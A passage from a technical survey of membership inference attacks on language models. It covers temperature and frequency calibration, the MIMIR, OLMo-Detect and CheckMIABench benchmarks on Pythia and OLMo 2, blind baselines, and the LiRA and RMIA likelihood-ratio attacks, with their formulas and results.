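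### Token frequencies and temperature

The remaining option is to estimate difficulty without any second model, as the zlib ratio does. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) uses word counts instead, in a method called DC-PDD. The attacker gets the target's probability for each token of the text, counts how often each token occurs in a large public corpus, combines the two into a score, and compares the score with a threshold. The public corpus stands in for the target's pre-training data, and nobody has to train anything. Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, give the score as

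$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\min\big(-p(x_i)\log q(x_i),\;a\big)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the target's probability for the token in its context, $q(x_i)$ is the token's share of the public corpus, and $a$ is an upper limit that the attacker chooses. $F$ contains only the first occurrence of each token, because later repetitions are easy to predict.

A high score suggests that a text is a member. Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of the public corpus and the target predicts it with a probability of 0.9. It contributes 0.9 × 3.0, or 2.7. If "harmonium" makes up one token in ten million and the target predicts it with a probability of 0.2, it contributes 0.2 × 16.1, or 3.2, which is more than "the" contributes despite the much lower probability. This weighting lowers the scores of non-members that are easy to predict only because they consist of common words. The upper limit keeps a single rare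 word from deciding the result.

Frequencies ignore context, however. The word "merchantability" is rare in general text but almost certain at its place in a licence notice, so the notice would get a score like that of a memorised document. zlib has the same limitation. Even so, DC-PDD was the strongest earlier method on most of the benchmarks that Zare Zade and colleagues used.

Their own method, ACMIA, makes a reference out of the target by changing its temperature. The temperature $\tau$ is a number that controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

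$$p_\tau(z)=\frac{p(z)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/\tau}}$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Zare Zade and colleagues treat the flattened model as an imitation of one that has trained too little, and the sharpened model as an imitation of one that has overfitted. For $\tau>1$, their basic score is

$$\text{AC}(x)=L_\tau(x)-L(x)$$

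where $L_\tau$ is the loss at the higher temperature. This is the calibration formula again, with the flattened model's loss as the difficulty $d(x)$ and the sign turned round so that members score high.

For example, if only three tokens are possible at a position, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. This flattening raises the loss by 0.29 if the text continues with the first token, which counts towards membership, and lowers it by 0.68 if the text continues with the third, which counts against membership.

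Two variants refine this. DerivAC measures how fast the loss rises as the temperature increases slightly from a chosen value. (The paper gives this score with opposite signs in different places; the sign used here agrees with AC.) NormAC takes the token's log-probability at the chosen temperature, subtracts the model's expected log-probability at that position, and divides by the standard deviation. It therefore needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while AC and DerivAC need only the loss on the text at different temperatures.

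Raising a model's temperature only loosely imitates training it less. A model trained less would lack particular facts and phrases, whereas a higher temperature flattens every prediction by the same rule. The losses at both temperatures also come from a model that may have trained on the text, so neither shows how a model that hadn't would behave.

The attacker also has to choose the temperature. Zare Zade and colleagues chose it using labelled members and non-members, then reported results at the best value. An attacker without such labels could probably tune it on an open model with known training data and reuse it on another model. On a benchmark of Chinese patents, the best temperature for AC lay between about 2.1 and 2.6 for nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

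AC's advantage over a real reference model depends on the kind of text. Zare Zade and colleagues tested attacks on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using held-out texts that could share up to 80% of their 13-token sequences with the members. On Wikipedia, the AUC was 0.533 for the LOSS attack, 0.605 for AC and 0.630 for calibration with a very small Pythia model. On GitHub code, it was 0.739 for the LOSS attack, 0.753 for AC and 0.639 for calibration with the small model. The small Pythia model was trained on the same corpus as the target, so as a reference it has the same limits that GPT-2 Small had in the first extraction experiments.

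## Calibrated attacks on the pre-training data of Pythia and OLMo 2

Most of the strong results so far come from attacks on fine-tuned models. To test an attack on pre-training data, researchers need to know which texts are members, so they need a model whose developers have published the whole training corpus. Two families of open models qualify and have benchmarks built on them. The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 on four to six trillion tokens of web pages, code and academic papers, depending on the size of the model.

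### Five attacks on Pythia

In 2024, Duan and colleagues built a benchmark called MIMIR from the Pile. Its members come from the Pile's training portion and its non-members from the test portion, which Pythia never trained on. It has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven sources, and 10,000 of each from the Pile as a whole. Every text comes from a document of more than 100 words and is cut off after 200 words. The researchers also removed any non-member that shares more than 80% of its 13-word sequences with the training portion.

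Duan and colleagues attacked Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, each trained for about one pass over the data. They ran the LOSS attack and three attacks calibrated with zlib, neighbours and a single reference model respectively. They also ran Min-K%, which averages the loss over only the 20% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The table gives the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model.

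| Source of the texts | LOSS | Min-K% | zlib | Neighbours | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.579 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.582 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.559 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.555 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.512 | 0.515 | 0.565 |
| Generated mathematics problems | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.481 | 0.475 | 0.512 |
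| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.559 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.511 | 0.558 |

With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.013, so many of the differences within a row could be due to chance. On the whole Pile, where the samples are ten times larger, calibration with zlib or neighbours made almost no difference to the LOSS attack. Only the reference model helped, and even its AUC was 0.558, so a random non-member outranks a random member about 44% of the time.

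Larger models were slightly easier to attack. On the whole Pile, the reference attack's AUC rose from 0.511 for the 160-million-parameter model to 0.558 for the largest, and the LOSS attack's AUC rose from 0.502 to 0.513. Duan and colleagues think larger models overfit more. The attacks also did better on versions of Pythia trained on the original Pile than on versions trained on a deduplicated copy, as one would expect if repeated texts leave a stronger trace in the model.

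GitHub code probably looks like an exception because of how the benchmark was built. Source files share so much text that the 80% filter rejected most ordinary non-members and kept a small, unusual group, while the members were not filtered. The LOSS attack correctly labels these files as non-members because unusual files have a high loss whether or not the model trained on them. Duan and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, but the reference attack's results support it. The reference model also has a high loss on the unusual files, so subtracting its loss removes most of the advantage, and only on GitHub did the reference attack do worst of the five. zlib did best there because a file's compressed size does not depend on how rare its contents are in the training corpus.

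### Finding a reference model by trial

The reference model was StableLM, an open model with 3 billion parameters from Stability AI. Duan and colleagues chose it after trying eight models. The next table gives the AUC with each of them, again for the largest Pythia model. All eight were freely available, so an attacker who cannot afford to train a reference model faces the same choice.

| Reference model | Parameters | Wikipedia | Web pages | arXiv | Hacker News |
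|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 0.514 | 0.548 | 0.546 | 0.534 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 0.522 | 0.555 | 0.541 | 0.545 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.528 | 0.538 | 0.555 | 0.559 |
| SILO | 1.4 billion | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.540 | 0.453 |
| Smaller Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.517 | 0.555 | 0.581 | 0.561 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 0.546 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
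| StableLM | 3 billion | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.555 | 0.565 |

The weaker candidates differ too much from the target in capability, share training data with it, or both. DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 Small are far less capable than a model with 12 billion parameters, and the experiments on fine-tuned GPT-2 showed how quickly a reference loses its value when its perplexity differs from the target's. The others are larger, but GPT-Neo and the smaller Pythia model trained on the Pile itself, OPT's corpus includes several of the Pile's sources, and LLaMA's probably overlaps heavily with it.

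Overlap weakens the attack in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose that training on a text lowers a model's loss on it by $\delta$, and that the reference model also trained on a share $o$ of the members. The calibrated scores of members and non-members then differ on average by

$$\delta - o\,\delta = (1-o)\,\delta$$

If the reference trained on 80% of the members, four fifths of the signal disappears. In the earlier example, the letter about a harmonium had a loss of 3.4 under the target and 3.9 under a reference that had not trained on it. If the reference had trained on the letter too, its loss would also be about 3.4, and the letter would look like the licence notice, a non-member with a difference of zero.

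The signal can change sign if the reference learned the members better than the target did. This may have happened with SILO, a model trained on openly licensed text, including the Hacker News part of the Pile. With SILO as the reference, the AUC on Hacker News was 0.453 for the largest Pythia model and 0.398 for the 160-million-parameter model. SILO's corpus is much less varied than the Pile, so Hacker News probably made up a larger share of its training.

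A good reference model should have trained on the same kind of data as the target but on different documents. These requirements conflict at the scale of pre-training, because a model needs an enormous corpus to match a capable target, and anyone who collects one takes most of the public web, including the same Wikipedia, arXiv and GitHub. StableLM violates the second requirement as badly as any of the others, because its corpus of more than a trillion tokens included data from the Pile. Duan and colleagues suggest that it still worked as a reference model because its larger corpus taught it to predict non-members about as well as the target does, while the target had overfitted to some of its members. A document may also leave a weaker trace in a model trained on a trillion tokens than in one trained on the deduplicated Pile, which has about 208 billion.

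This explanation came after the result and would not have led an attacker to choose StableLM. Duan and colleagues could compare the candidates only because they knew which texts were members, which an outsider does not know. On arXiv papers, the smaller Pythia model would have been a better choice. Averaging the scores from all eight references also worked poorly, perhaps because the models divide text into different tokens and their losses are not on the same scale. StableLM's success did not carry over to OLMo 1, the predecessor of OLMo 2, where it gave AUCs between 0.479 and 0.510 on Wikipedia, Reddit and a web corpus called C4.

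### Testing the two causes of failure

Duan and colleagues blame the weak results on the huge pre-training corpus, the single pass over it, and the wording that members and non-members share. To test the effect of corpus size, they attacked checkpoints of Pythia saved during training. For each checkpoint, they sampled members from the 100 training steps before it and compared them with the same 1,000 non-members. The attacks started near chance, when the model predicted all text badly, and improved sharply over the next few thousand steps. They then slowly got worse as the model processed more data. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, however, they stayed near chance throughout.

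The decline is consistent with each text mattering less as the corpus grows, but Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also fell during most of the run, so a text near the end changed the model less than one near the beginning. Testing only on recent members also makes the attacks look stronger than they would be on a typical member, because models partly forget what they trained on long ago.

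To test the effect of the number of passes, they used models with 2.8 billion parameters that another team had trained to study repeated data. Each processed 55 billion tokens in total, but one saw 55 billion different tokens once and another saw about 4 billion tokens 14 times. The AUC rose roughly in proportion to the number of passes. The models that made more passes also had smaller datasets, so this experiment also does not separate the effect of repetition from that of size. It does show that a small, repeated dataset is easier to attack than a large one seen once, which is the comparison that matters for pre-training. Calibration with a reference model helped most early in training and after many passes.

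To test the second cause, Duan and colleagues drew new non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training portion, and attacked the largest Pythia model again. Each table cell gives the AUC with ordinary non-members first, then with the low-overlap ones.

| Attack | Wikipedia | Biomedical papers | arXiv | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS | 0.516 → 0.666 | 0.506 → 0.780 | 0.527 → 0.787 | 0.678 → 0.878 |
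| zlib | 0.524 → 0.631 | 0.506 → 0.772 | 0.521 → 0.780 | 0.690 → 0.908 |
| Neighbours | 0.520 → 0.612 | 0.497 → 0.737 | 0.519 → 0.773 | 0.660 → 0.877 |
| Reference model | 0.579 → 0.677 | 0.559 → 0.595 | 0.555 → 0.715 | 0.559 → 0.615 |

Every attack improved, but these figures do not measure how well an attack would detect membership if texts overlapped less. The members are the same, so the target has memorised them no better. The new non-members are unusual texts, which any model would find hard. The attacks would improve by much the same amount against a model trained on similar documents but on none of these members. Duan and colleagues make a related point and warn researchers against adopting this filter as a benchmark.

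The table is more useful as a test of the corrections. A correction should cancel the extra difficulty of unusual texts, and the reference model did so best. On biomedical papers its AUC rose by 0.036, compared with 0.274 for the LOSS attack. zlib and neighbours cancelled almost nothing, although neighbours should do better than zlib because an altered copy of an unusual text is also unusual. The reason is probably that a member contains many phrases that also occur in other training documents, and changing a word in a familiar phrase raises the loss sharply. A low-overlap text has few such phrases, so its loss changes less and it looks like a non-member.

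### Classifiers that never see the model

Duan and colleagues also tried the common shortcut of using newer texts as non-members. They replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the latest article in the Pile. Against the largest Pythia model, the AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.680 for the LOSS attack and from 0.579 to 0.796 for the reference-model attack. On arXiv papers, the AUC was already 0.723 with non-members from August 2020, the month after the Pile's arXiv collection ends, and reached 0.795 with non-members from June 2023.

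Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, asked how well one can do on such test sets without a model. They tried three kinds of blind classifier, meaning one that sees the text but never queries the target:

- a rule that calls a text a member if it mentions no date after a cut-off
- a standard classifier that learns from word counts
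- a search for words or phrases that occur in many members and almost no non-members

The learned classifiers trained on part of each test set and classified the rest. The table compares their results with the best previously reported for a real attack.

| Test set | Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages before 2017; after 2022 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
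| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised; books from 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | Articles from the Pile; articles after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers from the Pile; papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | All papers before March 2023; papers from that month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023; from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
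| Project Gutenberg | Books added before February 2019; added later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | Image captions in English; captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Some of the signs of membership are trivial. In the set with all older arXiv papers, a paper that cites nothing from 2022 or later is certain to be a member, and this rule alone found 10.6% of the members with no false positives. The test set for Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, deliberately took members and non-members from the same period, 1850 to 1910. But the library had changed the notice at the front of its files, and links that once ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Without the notices, the classifier still caught 16.6% of members at an FPR of 1%. Even one month made a difference, because papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February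 to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the attacks, since most blind classifiers were trained on labelled examples of members and non-members, and most attacks had none. It proves that these test sets cannot show whether the attacks detect anything besides dates or file formats, but not that the attacks detect those features. Das and colleagues recommend that researchers use models with a random split between training and test data or, failing that, compare every attack with a strong blind classifier.

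These differences may still be useful to an attacker. For example, an article's date gives a publisher some evidence of whether the article was in a model's training data. But the publisher already knows the date and doesn't need an attack to find it.

### What calibration corrects for

On the Wikipedia test set with newer non-members, the best attack was calibrated with StableLM and had an AUC of 0.796, almost the same as the blind classifier's 0.799. This is surprising at first because calibration is meant to remove differences unrelated to membership.

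Write $m(x)$ for the amount by which training on a text lowered the target's loss, which is zero for a non-member. The target's loss is the true difficulty minus this amount, $L(x)=d(x)-m(x)$. With an estimate $\hat d(x)$ of the difficulty, the calibrated score is

$$L(x)-\hat d(x) = -m(x)+\big[d(x)-\hat d(x)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the error of the estimate. If its average is the same for members and non-members, it only adds noise; otherwise, the attack measures the difference in average error as well as memorisation.

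If the scores of both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread $\sigma$, and their averages differ by $\Delta$, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that training on a text lowers its loss by 0.02 on average, and that the losses of different texts vary with a spread of 0.6. Suppose also that newer texts are 0.40 harder for the target but only 0.30 harder for the reference model, whose training data is more recent.

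| Score | Non-members | Difference in averages | Spread | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | Same period | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Raw loss minus reference loss | Same period | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Raw loss | Newer | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Raw loss minus reference loss | Newer | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.80 |

In the first two rows, calibration works as intended. It preserves the effect of training and reduces the noise around it, but the effect is so small that the AUC only reaches 0.56. In the last two rows, the reference cancels three quarters of the extra difficulty of the newer texts. The remaining difference of 0.10 is still five times the effect of memorisation, and the smaller spread makes it easier to detect, so the AUC goes up.

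Calibration with a reference model corrects for the difficulty that the two models share, but it makes differences in what they learned in training more visible. Duan and colleagues suspect that this happened with StableLM, whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. A reference with the same cut-off date as the target would avoid this error. However, any systematic difference between the two models' training data can have the same effect if members and non-members also differ in that respect.

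### Matched texts from OLMo 2

The most careful test so far is OLMo-Detect, which Shi and colleagues published in October 2026. It covers nine sources of text from the three stages of OLMo 2's training: pre-training, then mid-training, a shorter run on a smaller mixture of higher-quality text, and finally post-training, which taught the model to follow instructions. The targets were the finished models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

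Shi and colleagues first looked for non-members. For some sources, they could use texts that the developers had held back. For others, the only unused texts were those that had failed a quality filter. Low-quality texts would be easy to tell from members, so the benchmark compares web pages that only just failed with members that only just passed. The two groups' average filter scores were 0.01809 and 0.01811. Shi and colleagues then searched each model's entire training corpus and discarded every candidate with at least 20% of its 13-token sequences in that corpus. On average, the remaining non-members shared 5.3% of their sequences with it.

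They chose the members to resemble these non-members. A program started from a random selection and swapped texts in and out for ten million steps to bring the token frequencies and, where available, the dates of the two groups closer together. It accepted some swaps that made the match worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre selection. Both groups have the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens. A blind classifier based on word counts had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every source, so word choice alone does not reveal membership.

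The table gives the AUC of four of the 15 attacks that needed no labelled training examples, and the average for all 15. DC-PDD weights each token by its frequency in a public corpus. The figures by stage are averages over the four model sizes, and those by size are averages over the three stages.

| Attack | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training | All stages | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
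| zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| DC-PDD | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Loss alone | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Neighbours | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Average of the attacks | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The best of these attacks is zlib, which dates from 2020. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for the loss alone, so its small lead over the loss is probably real. Its lead over DC-PDD may be due to chance. The zlib ratio also depends on text length, which the benchmark matches on average but not text by text, so part of the lead could come from length. At an FPR of 5% on pre-training data, DC-PDD did best of the four, detecting 14% of members, compared with 13% for zlib, 9% for the loss alone and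 7% for neighbours.

Calibration with neighbours did worse than no calibration, and much of the gap comes from one source of post-training data. Its texts are mathematics problems that follow several worked examples, which are the same for members and non-members. On these texts, the loss alone had an AUC of 0.89, while calibration with neighbours had an AUC of 0.57. This is probably because most of the altered words fall in the shared examples, where a change reveals nothing about the final problem.

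Mid-training data looks much easier to detect because of three sets of mathematics problems, one in mid-training and two in post-training. The problems come from GSM8K and MATH, two collections written or assembled for training and testing models. Shi and colleagues found that attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 averaged 0.86 on these three sets and 0.59 on everything else. Without the three sets, the averages for the three stages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. Mathematics in general was not easy to detect, since web pages about mathematics scored 0.57.

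Exact repetition does not explain the result. The MATH problems occurred 1.5 times each in the training data and scored 0.74, while web pages occurred nine times and scored 0.62. But OLMo 2's mid-training data included MetaMath, a collection of reworded questions from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. A count of exact copies would miss the reworded questions, and training on near-copies can leave almost as strong a trace as training on the original.

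The AUCs rise with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then level off. The larger models were also trained for more passes over the pre-training corpus, with one pass for the two smallest models, 1.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for the largest. Some of the rise may come from this repetition. The extra passes also make it more surprising that the largest model was hardly easier to attack than the 13-billion-parameter one.

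The results were similar for models other than OLMo 2. On web text from the pre-training data of three small models from other developers, five of the attacks had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.64, all within 0.04 of the same attack's AUC on an OLMo 2 model of similar size. On GSM8K, the AUCs for OLMo 3 were at least 0.95.

Training on labelled examples did not help much. The best attack that did so reached an AUC of 0.68 with examples from the same source and 0.61 with examples from other sources. Shi and colleagues also tested the method of Zhang et al., which fine-tunes a copy of the target further and uses it as the reference. It lowered the average AUC of every attack they combined it with, by 0.01 for the loss alone and 0.04 for zlib. This supports the suspicion that the method's gains on earlier benchmarks came partly from the dates of the texts.

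OLMo-Detect leaves out reference models because its rules allow access only to the target model. Its best score of 0.68 is therefore the most that corrections using only the target achieved, and the benchmark does not test calibration with reference models, which did best in MIMIR.

### The same non-members with unmatched members

To measure how much the matching matters, Shi and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark for seven of the nine sources. They kept the non-members and replaced the members with random ones from the same sources, keeping only the number of texts and tokens equal. The AUC of every attack changed significantly on at least three of the seven sources. The largest change was 0.42, for the EM-MIA attack on web pages about mathematics.

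On those pages, the AUC of the loss alone rose by 0.29 and that of zlib fell by 0.31. Repetitive members could produce both effects, since repetition lowers the loss but raises the zlib ratio, as it did for GPT-2's loops. The random members were also much older, with an average date in 2011 compared with 2019 for the non-members. The largest change in AUC was 0.12 for neighbours and 0.16 for DC-PDD.

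An unmatched test set can therefore rank the attacks in the wrong order as well as inflate their scores. On the unmatched pages alone, dividing by the compressed size would seem to make the attack much worse, but on the matched pages it raised the AUC from 0.53 to 0.59.

### Splitting a corpus by the order of training

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the matching problem by using checkpoints saved during training. Developers shuffle a corpus before training, so at any point the texts that a model has already processed and those still to come are random samples of the same data. If the developers saved a checkpoint at that point and published the order of the data, the earlier texts are members for that checkpoint and the later ones are non-members, so nobody has to collect or filter texts afterwards.

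For Pythia they used the checkpoints from step 97,000, more than 95% of the way through the first pass through the training data. Four kinds of blind classifier had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six attacks on five models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. The zlib attack's AUC was 0.499 or 0.500 on every model. The standard error of each AUC was about 0.013, so the test could not have detected an AUC of 0.51, roughly that of the LOSS attack on MIMIR. The test also omitted attacks that use neighbours or reference models. Wang and colleagues say that attacks with many purpose-trained reference models can succeed on pre-training data but were too expensive for them to run.

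They also found a flaw in MIMIR. Pythia's developers removed duplicates from the training portion of the Pile, and MIMIR then removed non-members that resembled it, but nobody removed duplicates within the test portion. If a rare document occurs twice in the original corpus, one copy is removed when both land in the training portion, but both stay when they land in the test portion. The two portions therefore have different distributions, even though the original split was random. Wang and colleagues cite Meeus and others, who found that a word-count classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some versions of the benchmark. The correct procedure is to remove duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it, which only the developer can do.

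A similar objection applies to OLMo-Detect, although it was built more carefully. It excludes non-members that share more than a few long sequences with the training corpus, but it sets no comparable limit on what members share with other training documents. A member can therefore consist largely of boilerplate that also occurs on thousands of other pages, while the filter would have removed a non-member like that. The blind classifier used as a check would miss this difference because it counts words and ignores their order.

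The results by source fit this objection. The zlib attack had an AUC of 0.64 on the sampled code files, which each occurred only once in OLMo 2's training data but are full of sequences that recur across files. It had the same AUC on the web pages, but those had occurred nine times each, so the models had more opportunity to memorise them. On academic papers, which contain less boilerplate than code and had also occurred about once each, the AUC was 0.50 for zlib and 0.48 for the loss alone.

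## Likelihood-ratio attacks with thousands of purpose-trained models

Attacks on the pre-training data of Pythia and OLMo 2 did little better than guessing. Poor reference models may be the reason, since every model an outsider could download either differed from the target in ability or had trained on many of the same pages. Another reason may be that one pass over a huge corpus hardly changes the model's loss on most texts. The reason matters for privacy. If poor references are to blame, an organisation that can afford to train good ones could still work out which texts a model trained on, whereas nobody could if the effect on the loss is too small.

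To separate the two, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pre-trained more than 4,000 reference models for the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). These models had the same design and training recipe as the targets, and their training data came from the same source. The paper, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, is a revised version of their study of massive datasets.

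### How LiRA works

Carlini and colleagues introduced LiRA in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which treats membership inference as a choice between two hypotheses. The first is that the developer trained the target model on a random dataset that included the text, and the second is that the dataset left the text out. Many models are possible under each hypothesis, because the rest of the data and the randomness of training vary. The likelihood-ratio test divides the probability of the observed model under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second, and predicts membership if the ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more members at the same false positive rate.

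Nobody can calculate the probability of a neural network with millions of weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore reduce the model to one number, its loss on the text, and find out by experiment how that number varies in each world:

1. Collect a pool of texts that includes the candidates, and train many reference models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the models have then trained on any given text (its IN models) and half have not (its OUT models).
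2. Compute the loss of every reference model on the text.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the IN models' losses and another to the OUT models' losses. This takes four numbers, the means $\mu_{\text{IN}}$ and $\mu_{\text{OUT}}$ and the standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{IN}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{OUT}}$.
4. Compute the target's loss on the text, and divide the height of the IN curve at that loss by the height of the OUT curve.

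Writing $\mathcal N(L;\mu,\sigma^2)$ for the height of a normal curve at $L$, the score is

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{\mathcal N\big(L(x);\,\mu_{\text{IN}},\sigma_{\text{IN}}^2\big)}{\mathcal N\big(L(x);\,\mu_{\text{OUT}},\sigma_{\text{OUT}}^2\big)}$$

Because each model trains on a random half of the pool, one set of models serves for every text in it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the IN models' losses on the earlier letter about a harmonium average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the OUT models' losses average 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The table gives the score for three possible losses under the target model.

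| Target's loss on the letter | Height of the IN curve | Height of the OUT curve | Ratio | Chance that an OUT model has a loss this low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 2.13 | 0.088 | 24 | 0.6% |
| 3.7 | 1.09 | 1.21 | 0.9 | 16% |
| 3.9 | 0.08 | 1.99 | 0.04 | 50% |

A loss of 3.4 is 24 times as likely if the target trained on the letter. A loss of 3.7 is almost no evidence either way, though it is 0.2 below the OUT models' average. The spread of the losses matters as much as their means. If the standard deviation were 0.5 for both the IN and OUT models, a loss of 3.4 would be only 1.6 times as likely if the target trained on the letter. Plain calibration, which subtracts the OUT models' average loss, gives a loss of 3.4 a score of −0.5 with either spread.

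IN models are inconvenient for a real attacker because their training data must include the candidate texts, so the attacker has to know the candidates before training starts. The offline variant of LiRA avoids this. The attacker trains only OUT models, once, and estimates how often such a model would have a loss as low as the target's, as in the last column of the table. The attacker can then tell whether a loss is unusual for a non-member, but not whether it is usual for a member, which can make the attack much weaker. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports an AUC of 0.765 for the full attack and 0.556 for the offline one, with 256 models trained on CIFAR-10.

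Carlini and colleagues developed LiRA for image classifiers, where it caught about ten times as many members at low FPRs as earlier attacks. With classifiers, LiRA users usually transform the confidence $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ because this is closer to a normal distribution than the loss is. Hayes and colleagues tried both the loss and the average of the model's raw token scores on language models. The AUC was 0.678 with the loss and 0.576 with the raw scores, so they used the loss throughout.

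### RMIA and its continuous version

LiRA estimates four numbers for each text, including standard deviations, which are unreliable when estimated from only four or five losses. In 2024, Sajjad Zarifzadeh, Philippe Liu and Reza Shokri designed the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) to need fewer reference models. RMIA uses only an average from the reference models. It then compares the text with each of a population of other texts from the same source, to test which of the two the target model is more likely to have trained on.

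The attack first divides the probability that the target gives the text by the average probability that the reference models give it:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{\operatorname{mean}_{g}\,p_{g}(x)}$$

It calculates the same ratio $\alpha(z)$ for every text $z$ in the population $Z$. The score is the share of the population that the text beats by at least a factor $\gamma$:

$$\text{RMIA}(x)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\mathbf 1\!\left[\frac{\alpha(x)}{\alpha(z)}\ge\gamma\right]$$

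A small example uses the typical probability per token, $e^{-L}$, and a single reference model. The letter has a loss of 3.4 under the target and 3.9 under the reference, so its ratio is $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. Suppose four population texts have ratios of 0.90, 1.05, 1.22 and 1.82. With $\gamma=1$, the letter's ratio is higher than three of these, so it scores 0.75. With $\gamma=1.4$, the letter's ratio must be at least 1.4 times a population text's ratio to count, which is true only for the two lowest, so it scores 0.5.

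A score that counts wins can take only a limited number of values, five in this example. Many texts therefore tie for the top score, and the attacker cannot set a threshold that separates them. If 2% of non-members beat the whole population, the lowest nonzero FPR is 2%. Hayes and colleagues ran into this problem with a population of 10,000 texts, when RMIA gave no useful results at FPRs below about one in 10,000. Increasing the population to 300,000 removed the problem, but the attack then has to compare every candidate with 300,000 other texts.

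Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, replace the count with an average. Their attack, InfoRMIA, uses the logarithm of the text's own ratio minus a weighted average of the logarithms for the population:

$$\text{InfoRMIA}(x)=\log\alpha(x)-\sum_{z\in Z}w(z)\,\log\alpha(z)$$

The weight $w(z)$ is the average probability that the reference models assign to the population text $z$, scaled so the weights sum to 1. With equal weights, the letter in the example scores 0.5 − 0.185, or about 0.3, and a slightly lower loss would give a slightly higher score. This score doesn't require choosing $\gamma$, and ties are rare.

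Tao and Shokri point out that when the attacker is interested in a single target model, the population term is the same for every text, so it shifts all the scores equally and does not affect their order. For one target, InfoRMIA therefore ranks texts by $\alpha(x)$ alone, the target's loss calibrated by a kind of average over the references. Accordingly, the population's size made no difference to InfoRMIA in their results. They trained GPT-2 models for one pass on news items from the AG News collection and attacked them with four references. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

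| Attack | Population of 100 texts | Population of 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| RMIA | 0.857; 0.0% | 0.877; 1.6% |
| InfoRMIA | 0.878; 12.0% | 0.878; 12.0% |
| LiRA (uses no population) | 0.864; 1.8% | 0.864; 1.8% |

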